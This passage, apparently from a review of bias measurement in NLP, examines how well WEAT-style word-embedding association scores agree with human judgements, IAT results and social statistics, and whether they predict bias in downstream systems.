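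## Testing the scores against human judgements

An association score can match human judgements in direction, in size or item by item. The two match in direction, as they do when flowers come out as more pleasant than insects in both. They match in size if topics on which people have strong associations also get high scores. They match item by item if, for example, "nurse" scores as more female than "teacher" when people think of it that way. Any such match should also hold for new cases that nobody used to build or adjust the score.

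WEAT scores can agree with human judgements in direction, in size or item by item, and agreement in direction is the easiest to achieve. In the 2017 paper, all eight associations compared with IAT results matched them in direction, which would happen only once in 256 tries if each direction were decided by a coin toss. But a test that returned a d of 1.3 for every well-known stereotype would also have matched all eight. Calling one corpus more biased than another requires agreement in size, and correcting particular words requires agreement item by item.

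### Ratings of single words

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues had word2vec complete the analogy "she is to he as x is to y" and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each of 150 resulting pairs. At least five of the ten judged 72 pairs, such as queen and king, to be appropriate, and 29, such as nurse and surgeon, to be stereotypes. The workers saw only pairs that the vectors had produced, so we cannot tell from their answers which common stereotypes the vectors lack.

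Bolukbasi and colleagues also had workers rate how stereotypically male or female various occupations are, which allows a stricter test. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Each score is the difference between an occupation's distance to the average vector of the male words and its distance to the average vector of the female words. It resembles WEAT's association score but uses distances instead of cosines. The human ratings explained 65.5% of the variance in these scores (a correlation of 0.81), and women's actual share of the same occupations explained 45.2% (0.67).

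The vectors therefore match the stereotype better than they match the workforce. To check this, Garg and colleagues used the workforce figures to predict the human ratings and, separately, the vector scores. The errors in the two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.81. If two occupations employ the same share of women but people think of one as more feminine, the vectors tend to place that one closer to female words. This weakens the defence that gender associations are "simply veridical", as Caliskan and colleagues put it, because the vectors partly reflect an exaggeration that people share.

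Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, tested a much wider vocabulary. They compared association scores for 4,671 English words with people's ratings of how male or female each word is, on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlation was 0.63 for vectors trained on film and television subtitles and 0.59 for vectors trained on Wikipedia. The large number of words makes these figures precise, but a correlation of 0.63 leaves 60% of the variance unexplained, so the score for any one word can differ greatly from its human rating. The agreement was probably higher for occupations because people have clear gender stereotypes about many jobs but none about most words.

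### Size across topics

The 2017 tests covered too few topics for a good comparison of effect sizes. *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) covered 95. It used about 200,000 complete responses to IATs on pairs such as dogs and cats, astrology and science, and gay people and straight people, and averaged the responses for each pair. WEAT scores from word2vec explained 13% of the variance in these averages, a correlation of 0.36. This counts as modest agreement on new cases, because nobody had fitted WEAT to these tests.

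Bhatia and Walasek used the raw gap between the two concepts' association scores instead of the effect size d, because dividing by the standard deviation obscured the differences between topics. Their result therefore supports comparing topics by the raw gap, but not by d, the measure researchers usually publish.

They also tried to improve on WEAT. Psychologists had collected pleasantness ratings for 13,915 English words, on a scale from 1 to 9. Using the positive and negative halves of this list as attribute words raised the explained variance to 20%, but using only the ten most positive and ten most negative words did poorly. The best method used no attribute lists. It fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps the coefficients small) to predict each word's rating from the 300 numbers in its vector, then took the difference between the predicted ratings of the two concepts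 in an IAT. This explained 26% of the variance, twice as much as WEAT, although the regression had used no IAT results.

The regression's accuracy depended heavily on the words available. It explained 55% of the variance for IATs that used words, but only 12% for IATs that used pictures. For the picture tests, Bhatia and Walasek had to look up a single phrase for each concept. The vectors for "old_people" and "young_people" predicted an association in the wrong direction, as did those for "pepsi" and "coke", probably because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel. When participants supplied additional words for the picture tests, the overall variance explained rose from 26% to 32%.

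For the four attitude tests in the 2017 paper, Bhatia and Walasek report a correlation of 0.26 between WEAT and the human results, and 0.58 when they use their regression instead of WEAT. Anyone can reproduce the 0.26 from the published d values, but with only four data points its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any relation between WEAT and the human results.

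### Implicit or self-reported attitudes

Bhatia and Walasek also had eleven self-report measures for each topic, such as how much participants liked each concept. Their regression explained 26% of the variance in IAT scores, but only 13% in the best-predicted self-report measure, which was what participants believed their culture thinks. They conclude that language tracks implicit attitudes and not explicit ones. *Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) reached the same conclusion with contemporary English text, and found that the correlation with implicit attitudes persisted in 200 years of English books and in most of the 53 other languages tested.

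Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019), the last of whom co-invented the IAT, argue instead in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* that WEAT mixes explicit and implicit attitudes. They collected sentences that contain an attribute word such as "happy" together with either a group's label or a typical member's name, and had software rate each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In English Wikipedia and on Twitter, sentences with labels favoured African Americans over European Americans, while those with names favoured European Americans. They treat the labels as a counterpart of self-reports and the names as a counterpart of the IAT.

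This equation is an assumption, because writers choose their words about a named person as deliberately as their words about a group, and Wang and colleagues had no IAT results from these writers. But the reversal still matters when compiling target lists. A WEAT that uses "African American" may show the opposite association from one that uses "Jamal", and only the second is likely to match the race IAT.

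### Languages and decades

Lewis and Lupyan tested whether people have stronger gender associations when their language does too. They took career and family IAT results from 657,335 people in 39 countries, adjusted them for age, gender and the order of the blocks, and averaged them by country. Native speakers translated the IAT words into 25 languages, with words such as "man" and "woman" in place of first names. The scores from Wikipedia vectors correlated at 0.48 with the average IAT results of each language's speakers. For vectors from subtitles, which were available in 20 languages, the correlation was 0.50.

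Lewis and Lupyan call this a strong prediction, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.11 to 0.74 and 0.08 to 0.77. They are probably still too narrow, because they are calculated as if the languages were independent, and some, such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, are closely related. The difference between the results for the IAT and for self-reports is also not clear-cut. Neither correlation with participants' explicit answers was significant, but the one for Wikipedia was 0.34, and its interval of −0.06 to 0.65 overlaps most of the interval for the IAT.

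Their other test has the advantage of a preregistered prediction. For 31 IATs, they predicted that Americans would show a stronger association than Britons where the association was stronger in American text, and a weaker one where it was stronger in British text. The results supported this (t = −2.88). However, this evidence is not independent of Bhatia and Walasek's, since both studies draw on the same collection of IATs.

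Grammatical gender can distort comparisons between languages. *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages* reports that in 26 languages with grammatical gender, vectors for feminine nouns lie closer to words such as "female", even when the nouns name objects like spoons. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, describe how this affected a Polish test of gender and science. Most of the Polish science words are feminine nouns, so the test associated science with women, the opposite of the Polish IAT result. Removing the grammatical component from the vectors restored the expected direction. This correction is plausible, but the researchers made it after seeing the mismatch, so the corrected score is no longer a test on new cases. Turkish also gave the wrong direction, and grammatical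 gender cannot be the reason because Turkish has none.

In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) compared word vectors built from 2018 tweets with social statistics rather than human judgements. Across 99 countries, the gender association of government words explained 30% of the variance in an index of overall gender equality. Random word lists never explained more than 9% of the variance in any statistic. However, the researchers tested nine themed word lists against 18 statistics, which gave them 162 chances of a strong result. They also used a fifth of the countries to select the best words in each list and included those countries in the final calculation, so the percentages are probably too high.

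Garg and colleagues compared past surveys with word vectors trained separately on American text from each decade of the twentieth century. Researchers had asked people in 1977 and 1990 how strongly they associated adjectives such as "headstrong" and "fickle" with men or women. For 230 of these adjectives, the answers explained about 10% or more of the variance in the scores for the matching decade. Stereotypes of Chinese people recorded in surveys of Princeton students in 1933, 1951 and 1969 explained 14.6% of the variance. Changes in these stereotypes between 1933 and 1969 explained 47.2% of the changes in the vectors. This would be the most useful result for tracking bias over time, but its p-value of 0.014 suggests that it rests on only about a dozen adjectives.

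### Which beliefs the vectors recover

The studies report their results in different units. Converted to correlations, they compare as follows:

| Human or social measure | Study | Kind of agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender ratings of occupations | Garg and colleagues | item by item | 0.81 |
| women's share of occupations, 2015 | Garg and colleagues | item by item | 0.71 |
| gender ratings of 4,671 words | Lewis and Lupyan | item by item | 0.59 to 0.63 |
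| Hispanic share of occupations | Garg and colleagues | item by item | 0.53 |
| average career IAT | Lewis and Lupyan | size, across languages | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| stereotypes of Chinese people | Garg and colleagues | item by item | 0.38 |
| average IAT on 95 topics, using WEAT | Bhatia and Walasek | size, across topics | 0.36 |
| gender ratings of adjectives | Garg and colleagues | item by item | 0.31 or more |
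| Asian share of occupations | Garg and colleagues | item by item | 0.25 |

The figures are highest for occupations and gender, the standard example in this research. The figures for ethnic groups are lower. They exclude Black Americans because Garg and colleagues identified groups by surname, and Black and White Americans share too many surnames for that method to work.

*When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) is the most systematic comparison across kinds of belief. Joseph and Morgan asked 247 crowd workers about 57 kinds of people, such as judges, nurses and thugs. The workers used sliders to rate each kind on 17 dimensions: how good, powerful, active, old and female they are, what percentage are Black, White, Asian, Latino or Middle Eastern, and how much they bring to mind institutions such as family or medicine. Joseph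 and Morgan then scored the same words with a dozen published sets of vectors and many combinations of word lists and formulas. They also included three older surveys, one of which was Bolukbasi and colleagues' ratings of occupations.

The correlation between word vectors and survey answers averaged 0.32. Agreement depended more on the belief under study than on the choice of vectors, word lists or formula. It was good for gender and for links to medicine, family and the law, but among the worst for age and all five racial and ethnic categories. Joseph and Morgan found that, across dimensions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with the spread of the survey answers. If people expect roughly the same percentage of dentists, bankers and coaches to be Latino, there is little difference for the vectors to recover.

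The low figures for race therefore do not show that the vectors lack racial stereotypes. The workers thought that 42% of thugs and 47% of criminals were Black, among the highest figures in the survey, and the vectors ranked both words correctly against all the others. They did badly on "liberal", for which the workers' beliefs were less extreme. Overall, the vectors ranked 75% of pairs in the same order as the workers, and 82% for Bolukbasi and colleagues' occupations. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. These percentages are somewhat inflated because Joseph and Morgan calculated them after choosing the best-performing method for each dimension.

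Success with flowers and insects is therefore poor evidence that a method works for race. Nearly everyone prefers flowers, people say so openly, and the difference is large. These are the conditions under which Joseph and Morgan found vectors most accurate. Such a test can expose a broken method, but passing it does not show that the method works where attitudes are mixed and people hesitate to report them. VEAT's close match with human ratings has the same limit, because it compared themes such as rainbows and war. So does the 13% that WEAT explained across 95 topics, since WEAT could reach that figure by being right about topics like dogs and cats while being wrong about racial groups.

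The direct evidence on race is mixed. In Bhatia and Walasek's data, text predicted IAT results better for topics on which people feel cultural pressure to think a certain way, and race is surely one of those. But van Loon and colleagues found that the link between WEAT and race IAT scores across American cities disappeared once they controlled for how often Black names occur.

### Work from 2024 to 2026

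Later research has mostly extended the test to new models, with less attention to whether its scores match human judgements. Bao (2024) introduced a method based on the probabilities that BERT models assign to missing words, and reproduced well-known IAT and WEAT findings with 12 versions of BERT. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to two current embedding models, from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, using 20 artificial job advertisements in assertive language and 20 in caring language. As expected, the assertive ones were closer to male terms, with d between 1.01 and 1.45. But nobody rated the advertisements, so the study does not test whether the size of the effect or the scores for individual advertisements match human judgements.

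*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (November 2026) gave people the kind of word-sorting task that Bai and colleagues had developed for chat models. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that young people speak in ethnically mixed cities. Eighty participants assigned Straattaal and standard Dutch words to names typical of people with or without a migration background. The average score was 0.84, close to the maximum of 1, and many participants sorted every word stereotypically. Telling participants which language varieties and groups the task concerned made no difference to the scores.

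The study concludes that the task works more like an indirect questionnaire about explicit attitudes than like an IAT. If this is right, a chat model's score on such a task should be compared with the attitudes people state, and calling it "implicit bias" is misleading. But the Dutch example may overstate the problem, because someone who assigns Straattaal words to a name such as Mohammed may only know who tends to use them. That explanation is less plausible when someone assigns "guilty" to a Black person's name.

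### Whose associations a corpus contains

The participants in an IAT are a known group, even if they are not a representative one, whereas a corpus has no such group behind it. Some writers contribute thousands of pages and others a sentence, editors change what they write, and nobody knows how many of them would agree with the resulting text. The country studies show how loosely a corpus can match the people tested. Friedman and colleagues used only English tweets, so for much of the world they measured the language of people who tweet in English. Lewis and Lupyan did not know which language their participants spoke and assumed it was the dominant one in their country.

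One answer is that word vectors are meant to describe a linguistic community rather than individuals. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, which tests whether the word "people" is closer to words for men than to words for women, treats the vectors as a record of "collective concepts", ways of thinking that a community shares and that go beyond what its members think individually. This view is coherent, but it makes a high score a claim about the community's texts. Inferring the attitudes of a newspaper's staff or a country's voters from that score requires separate evidence.

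Charlesworth and Cunningham's result for historical books makes the same inference harder. If associations in nineteenth-century books correlate with the attitudes of people who took an IAT in the twenty-first century, the writers and the participants need not be the same people, or even have lived at the same time, for the two to correlate. Vectors and IATs may agree mainly because both reflect old, widespread preferences. A researcher who trains vectors on one company's emails and finds that they match published IAT results has therefore learned little about that company.

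### The dispute over the IAT

Doubts about the IAT also apply to studies that use it as the standard for WEAT. When people take the IAT twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.60. Roughly 40% of the variation in scores between people is therefore due to temporary influences or noise, and even a perfect measure of a stable attitude would be expected to correlate with single IAT scores at no more than about 0.77, the square root of 0.60.

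Researchers disagree more about how well the scores predict behaviour. In 2009 Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues pooled 122 reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physiological reactions. For behaviour towards Black and White people the correlation was 0.24 (about 6% of the variance), roughly twice the correlation for self-reports. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues objected in 2013 that this analysis included outcomes that are not discrimination, such as brain activity, and counted some friendly behaviour towards minorities as evidence of bias. They estimated a correlation of about 0.15 for race (about 2% of the variance), no better than self-reports. Greenwald and colleagues replied that even effects this small matter when they influence many decisions about many people.

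The low retest correlation matters less for validating WEAT than it seems, because the studies use averages. Bhatia and Walasek note that their results concern group-level associations and do not address the IAT's value for individuals. In Lewis and Lupyan's data, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.36, so the average for a typical country, with 1,145 participants, has a standard error of about 0.01. The countries' averages have a standard deviation of 0.03. Noise therefore explains some but not most of the variation between countries, and it would tend to weaken a correlation with language rather than create one. The averages also correlate with an outcome outside the laboratory, as countries with weaker associations between men and careers had more women among their science and engineering graduates (r = −0.54). Explicit answers showed no such relation.

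Averaging does not remove systematic errors, however. Some psychologists argue that the IAT partly measures how familiar or conspicuous the names and words are. Word frequency distorts WEAT scores, so the two tests could agree on race because Black names are less common in the text and less familiar to most participants. IAT studies provide evidence against this explanation for the IAT, since the preference for White names and faces persisted when the Black and White ones were equally familiar. The 2017 WEAT lists were not matched for frequency.

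### Does language teach people stereotypes?

All of these studies compare text with attitudes that already exist. Caliskan and Lewis discuss a stronger claim, which they call the causal embedding hypothesis, that people acquire stereotypes partly from the statistics of language. A child might learn that scientists are usually men without meeting a scientist or hearing anyone say so, because "scientist" often appears in the same contexts as "he". The hypothesis requires only that people use the same information as word2vec, not that their brains work the same way. There is some reason to think they could, since eight-month-old infants can find the boundaries between words in continuous speech by tracking which sounds occur together.

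The associations do occur in what children hear and read. Caliskan and Lewis describe a study which found that popular books for children up to the age of five link men with careers and mathematics, and women with family, more strongly than adult fiction does. Another study, which included recorded speech to children, found about as much bias as in language for adults. Either result shows that children could learn stereotypes from the language around them, but neither shows that they do.

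Lewis and Lupyan looked at vocabulary for evidence of causation. They found that speakers of languages with many separate words for men and women in the same job, such as "waiter" and "waitress", tend to have stronger gender associations. They argue that this is hard to explain if language merely mirrors attitudes, because such features of a language change slowly. The argument is stronger for grammar than for job titles, since English speakers replaced "stewardess" with "flight attendant" within a few decades, largely because attitudes had changed.

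As Caliskan and Lewis acknowledge, attitudes almost certainly influence language, and language could influence attitudes at the same time. A third factor, such as the age of a country's population, could also affect both. Countries with older populations had stronger associations (r = 0.64), even after Lewis and Lupyan adjusted for each participant's age. In a Carnegie Mellon University article about the study, Lupyan says that the correlation remains after various controls and "does suggest a causal influence", while Lewis stresses that the question needs longitudinal and experimental work.

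A longitudinal study would look for changes in text that come before matching changes in attitudes. Garg and colleagues' vectors cover the right period for the text, but large IAT collections began only around 2000. An experiment would give randomly chosen participants texts with different word statistics and test their associations afterwards. Caliskan and Lewis note that very few researchers have tried this, partly because a laboratory session may be too short to change associations built up over a lifetime of reading and conversation.

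## Testing the scores against what systems do

Developers who lower the WEAT score of their word vectors usually hope that systems built on those vectors will treat people more fairly. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT, but knew of no earlier research confirming that lower scores lead to fairer systems.

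### Changing the vectors and retraining the system

Their experiment set the pattern for later ones. Researchers make many versions of a set of word vectors, some less biased than the original and some more, and score each version with WEAT. They then train the same task model on each version and measure how much its error rates differ between groups. If lower scores mean fairer systems, the models trained on the lowest-scoring versions should have the smallest gaps.

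Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues changed the bias in word embeddings in two ways. First, they edited the training text. Deleting sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", lowers the bias, and deleting sentences that contradict one raises it. Second, they adjusted the trained vectors with an algorithm called Attract-Repel. It lowers the bias by moving "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper", and raises it by doing the opposite.

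Their first task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, pairs sentences in which "he" refers to a physician, for example, with sentences in which "she" does, and the gap is the difference in performance between the stereotypical and the anti-stereotypical versions. The second task was detecting hate speech on Twitter, in English and Spanish. Here they compared recall (the share of hateful tweets that the detector catches) and precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful) for tweets about different groups. They trained hundreds of models in all, and they report the correlations in scatterplots and words:

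| Task and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive, for precision and recall | none |
| English hate speech, gender | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | none | moderate negative, for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative for precision, in some conditions | positive for recall, with edited text only |

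The English hate speech results are more troubling than "none overall" suggests. The recall gap (recall for tweets aimed at men minus recall for tweets aimed at women) fell along with the WEAT score when Attract-Repel changed the vectors, but rose as the score fell when the researchers edited the text. Before any changes, recall was 6 points lower for tweets aimed at men, so a further fall in the gap would have moved it away from equality.

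The Spanish results are weaker evidence because they rest on fewer data points. The names on the migrant list also came from a study of which names people consider lower-class, so that test may measure class as much as migration. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that WEAT is still useful for studying bias in human texts, but that nobody should use it to measure progress in debiasing.

### When the word lists match the task

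The lists and the tasks may have concerned different stereotypes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered coreference the closest possible match to the WEAT tests, because both involve careers. But the WEAT career list consists of words such as "salary" and "office", while WinoBias is about physicians, secretaries and other specific jobs.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the task data. For coreference they used the WinoBias jobs and the pronouns. For hate speech they picked words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of each group. They made 45 versions of the vectors, more than twice as many as the earlier study had for each comparison. The table gives the range of rank correlations between d and the gaps in precision, recall and F1,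 which combines the two:

| Task and bias | Word lists | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| coreference, gender | from the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| coreference, gender | from the 2017 tests | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| hate speech, gender | from the task | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| hate speech, race | from the task | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

For coreference, the correlation goes from none to very strong when the word lists match the task. However, Katô and Miyao used the lists to change the vectors as well as to score them. With the task's lists, they moved job titles relative to "he" and "she". With the 2017 lists, they moved words such as "algebra" and "poetry", which should have had little effect on how the coreference system treated physicians and secretaries. The two rows therefore differ in how the vectors were changed as well as in how they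 were scored.

The result does show that changing a word's associations can change how a system handles that word. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that manipulating gender bias in the input embeddings of an older type of language model also changed the bias in a later task. But lowering the score on one list gives a developer little reason to expect better behaviour with other words. Even with matched lists, vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced an F1 gap of about 0.1 in coreference. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT in place of WinoBias.

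Matching the lists did not help with hate speech. Of the twelve correlations with matched lists, one is significant at the 0.05 level, about as many as chance would produce. Katô and Miyao suggest that the two tasks are of different kinds. A coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job, which is close to what WEAT measures, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

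### Contextual models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 existing models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. For every measure, they scored each group separately and took the variance of the scores, so a model that treats all groups alike gets zero. They then correlated the variance in CEAT, the version of WEAT that samples real sentences, with the variance in four task results. The first figure in each cell uses CEAT's usual pleasant and unpleasant words, and the second uses toxic and non-toxic words they chose by hand from Jigsaw, a toxicity-detection dataset.

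| Task result | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| false alarms in toxicity detection (Jigsaw) | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| false alarms in hate speech detection | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Across the three toxicity rows, the average correlation rises from 0.11 to 0.39, which supports the view that mismatched words hide part of the link. But the new words came from the Jigsaw dataset, so the Jigsaw row should have improved most if mismatch were the main problem. In that row, the correlations for gender and race stayed close to zero. The 0.91 is high, but it rests on only 12 models, five of which are versions of GPT-2. The other models were unsuitable for generating text.

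*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle et al., 2022) found no tangible evidence that intrinsic bias relates to extrinsic bias, but it compared only five models. With five data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at 0.05. In the paper's occupation task, a model guesses people's jobs from their biographies. None of the intrinsic measures had a correlation with this task stronger than 0.80 in either direction, and most of the correlations were negative. Delobelle and colleagues say this is expected because the task's score rises with bias. But WEAT's score also rises with bias, so a negative correlation would mean that models with stronger associations had smaller gaps on the task.

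Their comparison of template sentences is more informative. They scored BERT on 20 random selections of jobs, using neutral templates such as "There is the ..." and "The ... is there". When they used the vector for the whole sentence, some templates gave nearly unrelated or opposite rankings of the selections. Two scores that disagree this much cannot both predict the same behaviour well. The word's own vector gave more consistent results.

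Other intrinsic measures may do better than WEAT. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a small classifier (a probe) to predict gender from a model's vectors. The more easily the probe predicts gender, the higher the score, which they call compression. They reversed the usual experiment by debiasing the data for a task, training RoBERTa on it, then examining the vectors. In coreference, compression explained 82% of the variance in the F1 gap, against 25% for CEAT. In occupation prediction, compression explained between 0.1% and 35%, depending on how they measured the gap, while CEAT never explained more than 8%.

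The 82% comes mostly from a single contrast. These are the averages for the four coreference training sets:

| Training data | Compression | CEAT | F1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1.98 | 0.35 | 6.63 |
| names removed | 2.07 | 0.31 | 7.26 |
| copies with genders swapped added | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.30 |
| both changes | 1.54 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

Adding gender-swapped copies to the training data lowered both compression and the gap. Repeating the training with many random seeds adds points to the two resulting clusters but no new kinds of debiasing. The probe also had the advantage of using the task's own data. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) measured the occupation models' compression on WinoBias sentences instead, and the relation between compression and one of the occupation gaps almost disappeared (r² = 0.025).

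These models are all small by current standards. Bai and colleagues linked association scores to GPT-4's decisions, but they took those scores from the model's answers rather than its vectors.

### The task results are uncertain too

A weak correlation can also result from a flaw in the extrinsic measure. Orgad and Belinkov tested one occupation classifier on two versions of the same test set. For each job, they computed the difference in precision between women and men, then correlated it with the share of women in that job. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set and −0.89 on a version with equal numbers of women and men in every job. Precision depends on how many people in the test set have the job. If few of the men are nurses, misclassifying even a handful of other men as nurses can greatly lower the classifier's precision for men.

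The settings used to generate text also affect the results. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its choice of words more random, the share of its sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A shift that large could easily exceed the differences between models that an intrinsic score is supposed to predict.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) audited the ranking of job applicants with several families of measures. Three families, including one that checks how many of the top ten applicants keep their places, showed no problem in any of nine bias tests. Measures of rank stability and ranking quality did raise concerns, but one of the quality measures also flagged the original ranking, so its warning reflected poor ranking in general rather than bias. An auditor who used only one family could have missed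 a problem or mistaken a quality problem for discrimination.

### People in the text and people who use the system

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that there was no reason to expect a correlation. They define fairness as a system working equally well for different groups of users, whereas the coreference and hate speech tests compare groups of people mentioned in the text.

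They illustrate this with a program that labels messages as positive, negative or neutral. Its users live in the north, east, west and south, and each group complains about one of the others. Only southerners use the word "northern", and always negatively. If a developer removed the word's negative association to be fair to northerners, it wouldn't help them, because they never use the word. It would harm southerners, because the program would no longer recognise half of their negative vocabulary.

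Debiasing a group's name would make a system serve that group better only if its members used the name more often than other people, or used it differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite evidence against it. On Chinese social media, for example, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman. They accept slurs as an exception, because some groups have reclaimed them.

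The thought experiment proves that association bias and fairness to users can be independent, but not that they usually are. It assumes that people never write about their own group, but job applicants write mostly about themselves. An applicant is both the user of a screening program and the person described in the text, so an association between women's names and family words could affect applicants with those names.

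To test the claim on real models, Cabello and colleagues took 13, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and measured how well each predicted the words that men and women had chosen to fill gaps in sentences. They compared the gap between men and women with three bias scores, two of them variants of WEAT. They conclude that the measures are uncorrelated, but they report only the signs of the correlations. Calculating the coefficients from their published figures gives a less clear picture:

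| WEAT variant | Gap in how often the model's first guess is right | Gap in how highly the model ranks the right word |
|---|---|---|
| average of the first four layers, no template | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| final vector of the word in a template | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The correlation of 0.61 has a p-value of about 0.03. Since there were six combinations of bias score and gap, one such result may be due to chance. But 13 models are too few to show that the scores and gaps are unrelated, because a test on that many models would miss a true correlation of 0.5 more than half the time. There was also little unfairness to predict, as the gap in first guesses never exceeded 1.7 percentage points.

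### Stereotypes without an error gap

A system can demean people without making more errors about them. Blodgett and colleagues argued that this representational harm matters in itself, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that their classification tasks would largely miss it. On this view, stereotyped vectors may matter even if WEAT scores don't correlate with error rates.

Users see a system's output, not its vectors, and the two can differ. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) compared gender associations in GPT-2's training text, in its vectors and in 250,000 samples of its writing. The associations were stronger in the vectors than in the training text, but slightly weaker in the writing than in the training text. Bommasani and Liang point out that associations in the vectors that don't show up in the writing may still appear when someone trains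 the model for another task. This is a good reason to test again after such training, but the vectors still don't measure what readers encounter.

Cao and colleagues' results for generated text are the most direct evidence on this point, and they are mixed. CEAT with pleasant and unpleasant words predicted differences in sentiment between racial groups fairly well, at 0.67, but not between genders. When the concern is stereotypes, a low d is therefore a poor substitute for examining what a model writes.

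### Eight criteria for a bias measure

Bommasani and Liang's larger aim was to establish what evidence should make anyone trust a bias measure. They define bias as the distance between the associations observed and a set of reference associations that the user has to state. Suppose that "scientist" has a cosine of 0.30 with male words and 0.20 with female words. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reference is equality, the bias is

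|0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.2

If the reference is a workforce that is 70% male, the bias is also 0.2, but now because the vectors are less male than the workforce. WEAT always uses equal association as its reference. But Bommasani and Liang's measure is more vulnerable to anisotropy. Adding 0.65 to both cosines would leave WEAT's difference at 0.10 but cut their score from 0.2 to 0.06.

They take eight criteria from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to validate measures of things they cannot observe directly. They tested WEAT itself only for predictive validity. The other entries in the last column rest on the evidence from other studies:

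| Criterion | Requirement | WEAT and its variants |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | obvious cases come out right | yes in static embeddings, not always in contextual ones |
| Content validity | the formula fits the definition of bias | partly: it compares associations, but only for two groups and against equality |
| Convergent validity | it agrees with credible measures of the same thing | with the IAT in direction, less well in size |
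| Predictive validity | it predicts related outcomes | employment figures fairly well, system behaviour unreliably |
| Hypothesis validity | it helps to answer research questions | yes, for the study of texts |
| Consequential validity | its use does good | not established |
| Agreement between annotators | human judges give similar results | not applicable, since the calculation is automatic |
| Sensitivity | small changes in the settings matter little | weak, especially for word lists and templates |

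To test predictive validity, Bommasani and Liang compared scores for 104 occupations with American employment figures. WEAT had a rank correlation of 0.51 with women's and men's shares of the jobs in 2010, compared with 0.42 for their own measure and 0.07 for RIPA, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had proposed as a sounder alternative to WEAT. Across the decades of the twentieth century, the correlation was 0.71 for WEAT and 0.83 for Bommasani and Liang's measure. These historical figures are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because there are only about ten decades to compare, and any two quantities that drift steadily over a century will correlate.

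Employment figures describe society rather than how software behaves. Bommasani and Liang leave to future work whether such scores predict bias in later tasks, so a measure can do well on their tests even if it doesn't help a developer predict how a product will behave. They also designed both the tests and one of the measures they tested. As evidence of good consequences, they mention that HELM, a benchmark for language models, has adopted their measures, but adoption doesn't show that anyone benefits.

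### Before relying on a score

A team that wants to use WEAT as an easier substitute for testing its system first has to show that WEAT scores track bias in that system's behavior. It should start with the harm it wants to prevent and decide whether that harm would fall on the system's users, the people described in the text, or both, because this determines which gap between groups to measure. The test words should come from the task's own data, and the team should leave some of them out of any debiasing to see whether an improvement extends beyond the words it changed.

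The team then needs at least a few dozen versions of the model. It should make them with at least two debiasing methods, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' two methods gave opposite results on the same task. Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. The team should record the sign of each gap as well as its size, check both precision and recall, and repeat the comparison on a balanced test set. It should also measure the gap that remains when d is zero.

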